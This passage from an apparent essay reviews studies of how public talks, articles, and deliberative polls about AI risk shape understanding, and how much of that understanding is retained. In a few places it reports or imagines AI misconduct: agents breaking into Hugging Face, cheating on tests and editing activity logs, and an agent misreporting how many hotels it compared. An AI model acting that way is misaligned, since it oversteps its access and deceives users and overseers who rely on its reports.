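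The dummy argument differed a little more clearly from the real ones in its effect on risk estimates, since only two of the real arguments raised estimates less than it did. The dummy also provides a baseline, because some people will report a higher estimate after reading anything. The effect of a real argument is therefore how much more it raises estimates than the dummy does.

The AI Impacts ratings are not enough evidence to conclude that the public can't tell an argument from noise. If AI Impacts divided the 500 people evenly, only about 45 read each argument, and a few different answers could have changed the ranking. The average ratings were also close, all between 2 and 3.

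An appeal to expert opinion did worst at raising participants' estimates, which surprised AI Impacts because people use this argument so often in public. But the text gave 5% as an example of the chance that experts put on human extinction, while participants' own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. A participant who read the text carefully and trusted the experts should usually have lowered their estimate, so the argument may have failed to increase worry because people understood it.

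### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) examines a longer and more demanding presentation. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, drawing out his case and raising objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

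About 180 people came, and 89 answered an anonymous survey before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, assuming AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 stayed in the same range. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

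| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 15 relative newcomers also gained the most confidence in their estimates, rising 0.80 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.30 for the whole group. The fall among experts is based on only two people.

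The people in this audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and they were already worried. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, though they were not asked to assume that companies went unimpeded. The results may also exaggerate the effect on those who attended. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if those who were unimpressed tended to leave sooner, the remaining 89 would look more persuaded than the audience as a whole.

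Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the book, and he wrote the analysis with Kestin, who moderated the discussion. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but the people who had tried to persuade or question the audience also chose the survey questions and interpreted the answers. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some attendees may have raised their estimates because they felt they were expected to. The event also had no control group. A group that heard a talk on another subject could have shown how much estimates change just because people answer twice, although it would not have felt the same pressure to agree with Soares.

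Nobody asked people a question about the content, which is the most serious gap for judging what they learned. Before the event, estimates did not differ noticeably with familiarity, but afterwards people who had known less tended to give higher ones. Perhaps newcomers heard good arguments that the others had already taken into account, or perhaps they were less able to spot weak ones. The survey results are consistent with either explanation.

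During the discussion, Kestin suggested that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing and so may interpret human goals better. It might have helped if the survey had asked why a system that understands what people want might still not do it. Someone who could answer would have understood that knowing a goal is different from being motivated to pursue it, whether or not they found Soares convincing.

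Kestin and Soares point out that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident (correlation 0.29), and they interpret this as greater clarity. But people who watched Chen and colleagues' videos also became more confident, whichever account of AI they saw.

### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, reports a much bigger effect from about three minutes of reading. In a pilot study, 100 Americans, including 20 of Wilson's friends and family, each read one of four texts. 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI.

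In the AI Impacts poll, only 20% of people raised their estimates. Wilson's texts were longer, which may explain part of the difference, but Wilson also asked people to judge how much their concern had changed instead of measuring it before and after. People who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the person asking hopes for, and friends and family may be especially likely to give it.

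Wilson believes that people are sceptical because they don't understand the risks. When people said "AI is just a machine", Wilson often found it effective to explain that AI systems can pursue goals too literally. Yet in the study, the text with that explanation produced the smallest average increase in concern, with a score of 1.24, compared with 1.88 for a story about humans gradually losing control. The differences among the four texts could easily be due to chance (p = 0.179). A comprehension question would have directly tested the belief behind the study by showing whether the people who stayed calm were the ones who had not understood.

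It would also have had to check whether readers learned anything false. The text says that "AI systems interpret goals literally rather than understanding their spirit". This fits one of its examples, a program that avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever. It doesn't fit the coin agent, which learned a different goal even though its scoring rule was right. It also describes chatbots poorly, since they often work out what a user meant from a badly worded request. A reader who remembered the sentence perfectly would look for badly worded instructions, and might miss a system that had learned a different goal but still did well in tests.

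*What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes an experiment that comes closer to testing the effect of an explanation. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 issues, from fake videos to superintelligence. A random half saw only a short definition of each issue, while the rest also read a longer description with examples. For superintelligence, the longer description used an imagined AI system whose goal was to make as much money as possible. Such a system might try to take over the world's resources and would have a reason to stop anyone from turning it off.

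The longer descriptions raised average concern by only 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, which was not statistically significant. People's ratings of their own knowledge of AI also had almost no relation to their concern. Travis M. concludes that more information is unlikely to change people's minds much. But the experiment measured only concern, not what people had learned. Because people were assigned to the two groups at random, adding the street-light question at the end would have tested comprehension as well.

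Explaining how AI goes wrong may not frighten people much, though each piece of evidence for this is weak. Wilson's explanation of goals moved people least. In the AI Impacts poll, one of the least effective arguments was that developers repeatedly adjust AI systems until they behave as desired, without understanding how the systems work inside. Travis M.'s longer descriptions had little more effect than the definitions. If the pattern is real, campaigners who choose their material by how much worry it causes will tend to discard their best explanations.

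### Headlines, fear and hope

People can become more worried about AI without having the risks explained to them. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some saw five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. In the two experiments that used a five-point scale, these headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points compared with people who saw no headlines.

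Headlines contain little reasoning, so if five of them can raise people's expectations of catastrophe, a rise after a lecture can't by itself show that the audience followed the lecture. Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. They found no consistent sign that it does, and people remained more concerned about the present harms.

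Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, compared emotional appeals in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. One group read a frightening article about misuse of AI and loss of control, another read a more hopeful article, and a third read one that moved from fear to hope. A control group read none of them. All three articles explained that future systems could cause catastrophes, but the hopeful one emphasized promising efforts to prevent them.

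The frightening article raised people's ratings of the risk the most. In the control group, 2% chose the highest rating for existential risk, compared with 9% of those who read the frightening article. But readers found that article less credible, and Johanna's analysis suggests this limited its effect. Experts who make the risk sound as frightening as possible may therefore lose some credibility.

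All three articles also increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, though the differences between the three could be due to chance. Johanna suggests that readers of the hopeful article were more inclined to think regulation would work. That belief about oversight is more relevant to alignment than general fear is, but Johanna did not report testing whether readers knew what regulators could detect.

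Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each emotion, as a commenter pointed out, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. The hopeful article differed in facts as well as mood, because it told readers what people were doing about the problem. An experiment on tone alone would have to give every group the same facts.

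Articles that list AI's possible benefits can increase support for developing it, and articles that list its possible harms can reduce that support, sometimes by a larger amount. Even when the statements in an article are true, a reader could form a stronger opinion and still be unable to explain how an AI system might learn the wrong goal.

### Which messages win?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to find out which messages might get people to sign a petition or contact a politician. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about human extinction did worst.

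This method ranks messages well because people can't call everything compelling. But it shows only which messages they prefer to others. A message that came last might still persuade someone who saw it alone, as the catastrophe headlines did. The method also doesn't show what people would do. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely thought of AI's threat to jobs as a political matter, and they often felt it was up to them to retrain.

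Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find out what would mobilize people, so it would be unfair to criticize them for not testing what people understood about alignment. But a campaign that followed their advice could succeed without teaching anybody about it. A parent who worries about a child's attachment to a chatbot may have an excellent reason to support new rules without knowing why a system might behave well in tests and badly afterwards.

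Some organizations check what people know before they test messages. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey on how people define AI. The researchers ran it because their earlier work had found that the public poorly understood what AI is and how it works, and they wanted an accurate definition to use consistently in later experiments.

A real incident may be more persuasive than any of these general messages. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes July and August 2026 focus groups in which conservatives and liberals reacted moment by moment to scripts about AI. The July script used warnings from company leaders such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk as the reason to take catastrophe seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For August, Engagious replaced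 the warnings with the story of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to them.

Engagious also changed other parts of the script, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. We also don't know what participants thought had happened. They brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*, perhaps partly because the script mentioned science fiction. In *The Terminator*, machines turn against humanity, whereas the agents at Hugging Face were trying to cheat on tests that people had set them. The story was true, but it could have convinced participants that AI is dangerous while leaving them with the wrong idea of why.

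### Is worry enough?

Many campaigners would reply that this hardly matters, because a voter can sensibly demand brake inspections without knowing how brakes work. Wilson argues that governments have acted on major dangers because the public demanded it, and that AI safety needs the same pressure. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, says the task is "persuading people that they can make a difference," not convincing them that superintelligence is bad.

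The campaigners have a good point about priorities, because public support for a policy may achieve little until people care enough to act on it. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem, and argue that insiders and lobbyists have more influence over an issue when voters don't care much about it.

People may not need to fear a catastrophe to support safety rules. Participants in the first round of Engagious' focus groups backed all six policies they heard about, including government tests of AI systems, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Some of the policies may have seemed sensible to them for ordinary reasons, such as distrust of the companies.

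The commentator Anton Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a mass movement could do more harm than good, because movements need simple claims and fixed demands, while useful AI policy has to change with the technology. If campaigners had built a movement around a pause at the level of GPT-4, that demand would soon have become unworkable. Road safety campaigners can use death counts to decide when to move on from seat belts to car design. There is no such count for the risk that an AI system will escape human control, so supporters may not notice when their demand stops being useful. They may also drift towards causes that are easier to explain.

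Leicht concludes that campaigners should work through narrower groups. Someone who thinks the public can learn more might instead conclude from the same argument that if the right demands keep changing, supporters need to know enough to tell a useful change from a betrayal. Akshyae Singh, who trains content creators to talk about AI safety, tells Transformer that the dangers aren't hard to grasp and that experts often make them unintelligible.

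A related objection is that worry without understanding is easy to reverse. The drop in estimates when AI Impacts listed counterarguments fits this objection, as does the effect of articles about AI's benefits. The industry also has the money to answer its critics. Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political committees, has reported raising more than $75 million. However, Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and participants disbelieved many of its claims about health, food and the economy, so people who can't explain alignment may still be quite good at recognizing a sales pitch.

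None of these studies shows that people who understand an argument hold on to its conclusion any better, and a good reply should sometimes change their minds. Someone who understands the coin story should be reassured to learn that rearranging a few training levels largely fixed the agent, but not that many musicians like AI. Researchers could test this by giving each person one of these two replies after an explanation, then comparing people who passed a transfer question with people who failed it. If understanding helps, those who passed should be reassured by the reply about training and not by the one about musicians. People who picked up only the worry might be reassured by both replies or by neither.

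Understanding also affects what people can do with their worry. Engagious' script included a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis and a requirement that companies report worrying incidents. A listener with *The Terminator* in mind has an obvious reason to want the switch, but one who knows that some of the OpenAI agents tried to edit their activity logs would also ask how anyone would know when to use it. Both listeners would tell a pollster that they were worried and supported both policies.

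## How much of an explanation is left after weeks or months?

Someone may learn from a talk that a kill switch helps only if people notice the problem in time, but not need that knowledge until an election the following year. By then they may have kept the idea, kept only the worry, or lost both.

No known study has tested lay people's comprehension of an AI safety idea weeks after researchers explained it to them, though one may exist. Researchers in neighbouring fields are also asking for this kind of test. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), which is about teaching people to resist misleading AI output, argues that a proper trial would randomly assign people to different kinds of teaching and check after a delay how they actually use AI.

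### Tests that come too soon

The studies closest to this subject are of AI literacy courses, which teach people to understand AI and use it sensibly. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a workshop at one school improved how students used language models in a science task. But the test came two days after the workshop, and the study leaves retention and transfer to new tasks for future research. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025) describes a university course after which participants' ratings rose on all ten questions about AI literacy. Live attendance fell from 387 in the first week to 170 later, so the 145 people who answered the survey may have been keener than average.

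Even right after a lesson, a quiz on its content can make learning look broader than it is. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), trainees on an AI and robotics program improved on the quizzes at the end of each unit but not significantly on general tests of AI literacy. The groups were small, with 13 trainees in the first, so the general tests could have missed a modest gain.

The second experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* took place nine months after the first but used new participants, so it doesn't test retention either. The new participants credited language models with less cognitive capacity than the first group did (5.22 against 5.58 out of 7), but because they were different people, the drop can't be due to the videos' effect wearing off.

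Kestin and Soares surveyed the same people only before and after a single evening. The median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, but the estimate a month later is unknown.

### Explaining why the planet warms

Climate researchers have run the kind of test that AI safety lacks. Global warming is a reasonable comparison because many people have opinions about it without knowing how it works. Ranney and Clark's *Climate Change Conceptual Change* describes a survey of 270 park visitors and community college students in San Diego. Of these, 80% accepted that global warming was happening, but only 12% could say even roughly that gases in the atmosphere trap heat. Nobody correctly described the main step, in which the Earth turns visible sunlight into infrared light, which greenhouse gases absorb, so energy leaves more slowly.

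Ranney and Clark wrote a 400-word explanation that takes about two minutes to read. Readers explained the mechanism in their own words, and the researchers scored their answers from 0 to 9. Among psychology students at Berkeley, the average rose from 3.8 to 6.5 and was still 6.3 about four days later. A more varied group recruited online went from 1.9 to 4.8, then lost about a third of that gain, falling to 3.9 after five or six days. Ten of the 38 people in the online group did not come back for the last test.

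The longest delay was 34 days, in an experiment with 63 high school students. All of them had three 15-minute lessons on the mechanism in one week. One group also guessed six surprising climate statistics and then learned the true figures, while the other did the same with statistics unrelated to climate. Three days after the lessons, the first group had gained 1.14 points on a four-point scale and the second 0.91. A month later the gains were 0.8 and 0.3, so the climate statistics seem to have helped students remember the explanation. An expert who tells the coin story could similarly ask listeners to guess what percentage of training levels needed the coin moved before the agent did far better. The answer, 2%, should surprise most of them. Nobody has tested whether guessing it would help them remember why the agent went wrong.

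These experiments measured whether people could restate an explanation, which is easier than applying it to a new problem. The delayed tests had no comparison group of people who hadn't received the explanation, and participants answered much the same questions each time, so practice or outside reading may have improved their scores.

### Using an idea on a new case

The best comparison for transfer is a trial in Uganda. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices podcast on the ability of parents* (Semakula, Nsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes a podcast that taught parents of schoolchildren how to judge claims about medical treatments. Each main episode told a story containing a claim, explained an abstract idea, such as why one person's recovery doesn't prove that a remedy works, and gave a second example. Parents randomly assigned to the podcast heard two episodes a week for 7 to 10 weeks,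 along with recaps and a theme song, while a control group heard ordinary public health announcements.

The test had 18 multiple-choice questions, all about examples that were not in the podcast. Soon after the last episode, 71% of the podcast group passed, compared with 38% of the control group. A year later the figures were 47% and 40%. Adjusted for differences in schooling, the podcast group's lead fell from 34 percentage points to 10.

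Less than a third of the podcast group's lead over the control group remained. Semakula and colleagues also report that the podcast group retained 67% of its passing scores (47 divided by 71), but that figure counts parents who would have passed without the podcast. Studies of AI explanations could easily overstate retention in the same way, since some people will answer a street-light question correctly without any teaching.

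Children in the same project kept more. A year after nine 80-minute lessons with exercises, they still led untaught children by 40 points. Chesire, Kaseje and colleagues (2025) followed students in Kenya who had ten 40-minute lessons on similar ideas, and most of their lead lasted too (*Effects of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention*).

| What people learned | Delay | Advantage at first | Advantage after the delay |
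|---|---|---|---|
| US students: global warming, with climate statistics | 34 days | 1.14 points out of 4 | 0.8 points |
| US students: global warming, with unrelated statistics | 34 days | 0.91 points out of 4 | 0.3 points |
| Ugandan parents: health podcast | 1 year | 34 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| Ugandan children: health lessons | 1 year | 50 percentage points | 40 percentage points |
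| Kenyan students: health lessons | 1 year | 27 percentage points | 21 percentage points |

The first two rows compare students with their own earlier scores, and the others compare pass rates with those of an untaught group.

Semakula and colleagues suggest that more active practice could slow the parents' loss. The children's exercises may be one reason they did better, but other lessons at school can also reinforce an idea. Dropout probably doesn't explain the Ugandan parents' result, because 523 of the 675 took the last test and the average lead hardly changed under extreme assumptions about the rest. In Kenya, 27% of students missed the last test. Those students had scored lower to begin with, so the later pass rates may be a little too high.

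All of this teaching lasted much longer than a public talk. The Ugandan parents who listened for two months lost most of their lead within a year, so a 13-minute talk on misgeneralization probably won't do better. But AI is often in the news, so some listeners will get reminders, which the parents did not.

### A weekend in Dallas

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) followed adults for a year after a more intense experience, a deliberative poll called America in One Room. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer a survey, read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and answer the survey again. This one brought 523 registered voters to Dallas in September 2019 to discuss the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy. Another 844 voters answered the same surveys without deliberating.

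Attitudes shifted a lot, then mostly shifted back. Fishkin and colleagues scored answers to the 26 most polarized policy questions from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but was back up to 4.01 ten months later. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then fell back to 4.34. Once the researchers allowed for changes in the control group, the long-term effect on policy views seemed to disappear.

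Participants' scores on which party controlled the House and the Senate did not improve over the weekend, when nobody taught this, but they were higher ten months later. The participants had apparently started paying more attention to politics and learned it on their own. This is a benefit, but it doesn't show that they retained what they were taught. Fishkin and colleagues base their case on this general knowledge and leave the questions about the policies themselves to a supplement.

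Voting intentions differed most between participants and the control group. Just before the 2020 election, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% of the control group. Participants were also more likely to follow the campaign closely and to think their own opinions were worth hearing. Fishkin and colleagues call this a "civic awakening".

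Part of the gap in voting may have existed before anyone deliberated. The control group was already slightly more conservative, and its members were 11 percentage points more likely to have no education beyond high school. To account for this, Fishkin and colleagues used the control group to predict how each participant would vote, given their background, party and earlier opinion of both candidates. Participants with middling policy views still favored Biden more than predicted. The clearest explanation the researchers found is that the weekend shifted participants' policy views, which then led some to vote for Biden. But that accounts for only about two percentage points, and the rest of the difference is harder to explain.

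If an event about AI worked the same way, people might forget much of what the experts said but still read more about AI for the next year. They could end up better or worse informed than a memory test on the event would suggest, depending on what they read.

Fishkin and colleagues argue that fading attitudes aren't a problem for a government that wants advice, because it can ask people while the arguments are fresh. But a voter has to rely on whatever is left by election day.

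### How long does a way of putting things last?

Researchers who study framing, the choice of words or emphasis used to present an issue, have also measured how opinions fade. *Getting real* (2011) describes an experiment with 625 people that measured the effect of a news frame after one day, one week and two weeks, and found it surprisingly persistent. *How long do news framing effects last?* (2016) reviewed the research and found that most studies report effects lasting beyond the first exposure, but that much depends on whether people also see competing frames.

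*What a Difference a Day Makes?*, by Lecheler and de Vreese, tested the effects of repeated and competing frames on 1,324 participants. Repeating a frame did not reliably strengthen its effect, although it could when the second exposure came soon after the first. When frames competed, the most recent had the most influence. This may help explain why views reverted after Dallas, since the participants went home to an election campaign full of competing messages. Someone who hears a talk about AI deception on Monday may likewise have a different opinion by Friday if a company announces a medical breakthrough in between.

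Warnings about misinformation also fade. "Inoculation" prepares people for a misleading argument by showing them a weak version of it. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* cites a review which found that the effect starts to wear off after about 13 days without a reminder.

These studies measured opinions or resistance to persuasion, so they don't show how long comprehension lasts. Opinion doesn't always seem to outlast understanding. Ranney and Clark's online readers kept their increased acceptance of global warming while their knowledge slipped, but the Berkeley students kept nearly all their knowledge and lost almost a third of their small gain in acceptance.

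### What should people remember?

According to fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed, people form two kinds of memory of the same event. A verbatim memory holds the exact words and numbers, while a gist memory holds what the person took them to mean. In this theory, verbatim memory fades faster, and people tend to rely on gist when they make decisions.

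A listener who hears the coin story will probably soon forget the 2% and perhaps which way the agent ran, but may still remember that it learned something that happened to earn the same points. That listener would do badly on a recall question and well on the street-light question, so a study that tested only recall would underestimate how much they had retained.

People remember the gist they understood, which may not be the one the expert intended. "The AI was pretending" is as short and memorable as "the AI learned the wrong thing", and should last just as well. The vaguest gist, that AI can't be trusted, may last longest, but it wouldn't help them tell a lie from an honest error. Experts could therefore check what people understood before they leave, for instance by asking them to sum up the explanation in one sentence.

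Gist can fade too. Every episode of the Ugandan podcast stated its main point plainly, yet parents still lost most of their advantage. They may have remembered the point but not recognized the new cases it applied to.

The second theory is that people overestimate how well they understand things. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets, write out step by step how the devices worked, and then rate themselves again. Their ratings fell because trying to explain the devices had exposed the gaps in their understanding. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. Experts have it too. Ranney and Clark met environmental scientists and climate communicators who were distressed to find that they couldn't give even a 35-word account of how global warming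 works.

This predicts that some listeners will lose an explanation without noticing. Six weeks after a talk, they may remember that the explanation made sense and assume they could repeat it. Asking them whether they still understand misgeneralization would then measure their illusion of understanding. Somewhat encouragingly, Ranney and Clark's students who rated their own knowledge higher also tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.5). But many still misjudged their knowledge, and four days may be too short for the illusion to grow.

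Rozenblit and Keil's method also suggests a remedy. Before explaining how a system might pass every test and still go wrong, an expert can ask the audience to explain it. Ranney and Clark cite research in which asking people to explain a mechanism made their political attitudes more moderate, so the exercise might also temper the views of listeners who arrive very sure of themselves.

### How many people would a proper study need?

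Suppose researchers explain misgeneralization to one group, give another group an equally long talk on something else, and later test both with transfer questions. They would express the difference between the groups' average scores in standard deviations, which measure how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation is 20 percentage points, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations is six percentage points.

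The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where *d* is the true difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, which researchers call 80% power. With *d* = 0.3, each group needs about 174 people.

If half the effect remains after a month, *d* falls to 0.15. Because the formula squares *d*, each group needs four times as many people, or about 697, all of whom must take the later test. If 40% drop out, the researchers have to recruit about 1,160 per group, or some 2,300 in total. A study large enough to detect what people learned on the day could easily be too small to detect what they still remember a month later.

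Both assumptions are guesses, but the evidence gives a rough range. The Ugandan parents' lead in average score fell from 15.5 percentage points to 6.7, so 43% of it remained after a year. Among the American students, between a third and about 70% of the gain remained after a month. If only a third remains, each group needs 1,568 people at the end. A 40% dropout rate may be too pessimistic, since the Ugandan study lost 23% of its participants over a year, but its staff visited people in person. At 23% dropout, the original design would need about 900 recruits per group.

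Testing people before the talk would also reduce the number of participants needed. If those scores correlate at 0.5 with the later ones, adjusting for them cuts the number by a quarter, from 697 to about 523. The early test might make people think harder about the subject, so the researchers could skip it for some participants and see whether their later scores differ.

Studies of this size are feasible. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) describes a deliberative poll on climate and energy that surveyed 962 people who deliberated and 661 who did not, before the deliberation, after it and a year later. An AI study that only needed people to watch a video would cost far less per person.

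Even 697 people per group would give only a rough estimate of how much of the effect survives. If the later difference were exactly 0.15, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.25. The researchers could say that people had kept something, but it could be anywhere from roughly 15% to 85% of the original effect.

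## What do people learn when they deliberate with experts about AI?

A deliberative poll, like the one in Dallas, costs far more per person than a video, but it gives people a day or a weekend to learn. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs, has run several of these polls on AI. Its knowledge tests suggest that participants pick up terms fairly well but learn much less about how AI systems work.

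### From invitation to second survey

In October 2023, Meta, which owns Facebook, held a Community Forum on how AI chatbots should behave. Meta chose to hold it in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. According to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), the polling firm YouGov surveyed 16,344 members of its online panels, and 5,476 said they were interested. The organizers invited 3,974 of these people, and 1,545 took part. The 1,502 who were interested but not invited became a control group, and 1,108 of them completed the second survey. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), which analyzes three events on Stanford's online platform, says that organizers assign people to the two groups at random and pay participants for their time.

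Participants first received briefing materials, which an advisory committee had checked. The materials gave background on chatbots and set out 38 policy proposals with arguments for and against. One proposal would let chatbots use a user's past conversations without telling the user.

Over the weekend, people met by video in groups of about ten. Software managed the queue of speakers, nudged quiet members to talk, stepped in if someone was rude, and moved the group from one proposal to the next. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) explains that the format doesn't require people to agree or to convince each other. Near the end of each discussion, the group wrote questions for a panel of experts with competing views. After the weekend, everyone answered the survey again.

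The control group answered both surveys but got no briefing and attended nothing. Researchers can use it to subtract whatever would have changed anyway:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

Opinions about AI can change without deliberation. In the German control group, support for making chatbots as human-like as possible, even if users don't know, fell by half a point on a 0-to-10 scale.

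### What people knew before and after

Chang and colleagues asked participants five multiple-choice questions in both surveys. The table shows the percentage who answered correctly before and after the weekend.

| Question | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these is a way of using AI chatbots? | 40 → 45 | 40 → 45 | 60 → 63 | 69 → 76 |
| What are some challenges of using them? | 23 → 26 | 31 → 43 | 33 → 47 | 51 → 63 |
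| Which definition of how they work is accurate? | 38 → 37 | 44 → 49 | 41 → 47 | 30 → 37 |
| What does it mean when they have hallucinations? | 25 → 33 | 40 → 60 | 29 → 46 | 34 → 50 |
| What kind of data do large language models train on? | 23 → 27 | 28 → 41 | 13 → 21 | 20 → 24 |

On average across the five questions, the share of correct answers rose from 41% to 50% among Americans and from 30% to 34% among Brazilians. In every country, the largest gain was on the meaning of "hallucinations". But even after a weekend with experts, fewer than half the participants in each country could identify an accurate definition of how chatbots work. Among Americans, 30% could do so beforehand, which is close to the 28% who chose "guessing which words come next" in the Searchlight survey, though the questions differed.

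The briefing materials contained all the answers, so the test measured recall and perhaps comprehension, but not transfer. On questions with a single right answer, "don't know" responses fell as correct answers rose. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that people were learning something new more than giving up a false belief. If so, the deliberation may have helped people who had no idea how chatbots work without changing the minds of those who were sure that chatbots look up answers in a database.

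The report gives the control group's changes on the policy proposals but not on the knowledge questions, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the same questions twice or from following the news. Those two things alone are unlikely to explain a gain of 20 points, as in Germany on hallucinations, but they could explain a gain of five.

In November 2025, 319 Americans deliberated about AI glasses and other wearable devices in another forum for Meta, with similar results. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that the share who could identify an accurate description of "frontier AI", a term for the most advanced systems, rose from 51% to 79%, and the share for hallucinations rose from 38% to 55%. Scores rose less on how AI models learn (40% to 47%) and on what data language models use (12% to 13%, which could be chance). The lab concludes that deliberation clarified definitions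 but did not necessarily improve understanding of how AI works. This report doesn't give knowledge scores for the control group either.

A score of 13% is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the data question was unusual. It may have included a tempting wrong answer or a "don't know" option, or required people to tick several boxes. The gain on how models learn was probably smaller because participants spent their time on matters such as who should decide when a pair of glasses may record. People can form a sensible opinion on that without knowing how a model learns, so they had little reason to practice the idea. They would have heard terms like "hallucination" and "wearable" more often.

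The results on terms vary. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from CDDRL, the Stanford center that houses the lab, summarizes a forum that Meta held in October 2024 with about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Participants understood some facts about AI better afterwards, but technical matters such as hallucinations remained difficult. According to the summary, hallucinations usually come from flawed training data. That explanation is incomplete, and a participant who learned it would wrongly expect cleaner data to solve the problem. A model that composes likely-sounding text can make things up even if all its training data was accurate.

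### How close did the questions come to alignment?

None of the ten questions in the 2023 and 2025 tests covered deception, misgeneralization or oversight directly. The question on hallucinations came closest to deception, but someone can define a hallucination without knowing how it differs from a lie. Similarly, knowing that models learn from examples is only the first step towards understanding the coin story.

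Chang and colleagues also measured agreement with statements about AI. Agreement that chatbots "replicate biases that exist in the data they were trained on" rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. This is encouraging because the statement attributes a system's behavior to its training rather than to a programmer's rule. But people may have agreed because they had heard an expert say it.

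The forum did discuss a different kind of honesty. Participants considered whether a chatbot should tell users that it is a chatbot, and whether people should be able to use one to help with a relationship without the other person knowing. Most opposed this secret use. In both cases, though, a human decides whether to conceal the use of a chatbot. A participant could have firm and well-considered views on both questions and still assume that an AI system deceives only when somebody tells it to.

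### Approving what an agent does

Oversight came up more directly in a November 2025 forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people in the United States and India took part, and the companies involved were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if safeguards protected privacy or gave users control, such as by requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action.

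This is a reasonable condition and would prevent many mistakes. A user who sees the wrong date on a hotel booking can refuse it. But if the agent reports that it compared 20 hotels and found the cheapest, when it looked at only one, the user sees a plausible price and approves. This is the same kind of fault as calculator hacking. Final approval is only as reliable as the information the user has at that moment, much of which may come from the agent.

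A participant who had understood deception might therefore have asked for more than a button, such as a record of the agent's actions that the agent can't edit. The published summaries don't indicate whether anyone did. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists final approval among the controls that made people more open to autonomy, and reports that the discussions also showed the importance of education about what agents can do.

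A month earlier, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberation on AI law. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed proposals in the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions in areas such as work, health care and housing. The act doesn't focus on systems that generate text, so the results can't be read as opinions about chatbots or agents.

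Predictive algorithms can still learn the wrong goal. The street-light system would be an example, and so would a hiring system that learned to favor a detail common among past employees. A deliberation on this law would have been a good opportunity to test whether people understand misgeneralization, but the lab's summary gives no knowledge scores. The Colorado group is also small. Even if it were a random sample, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, compared with 7 for the national group.

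### Norwegians consider three uses of AI

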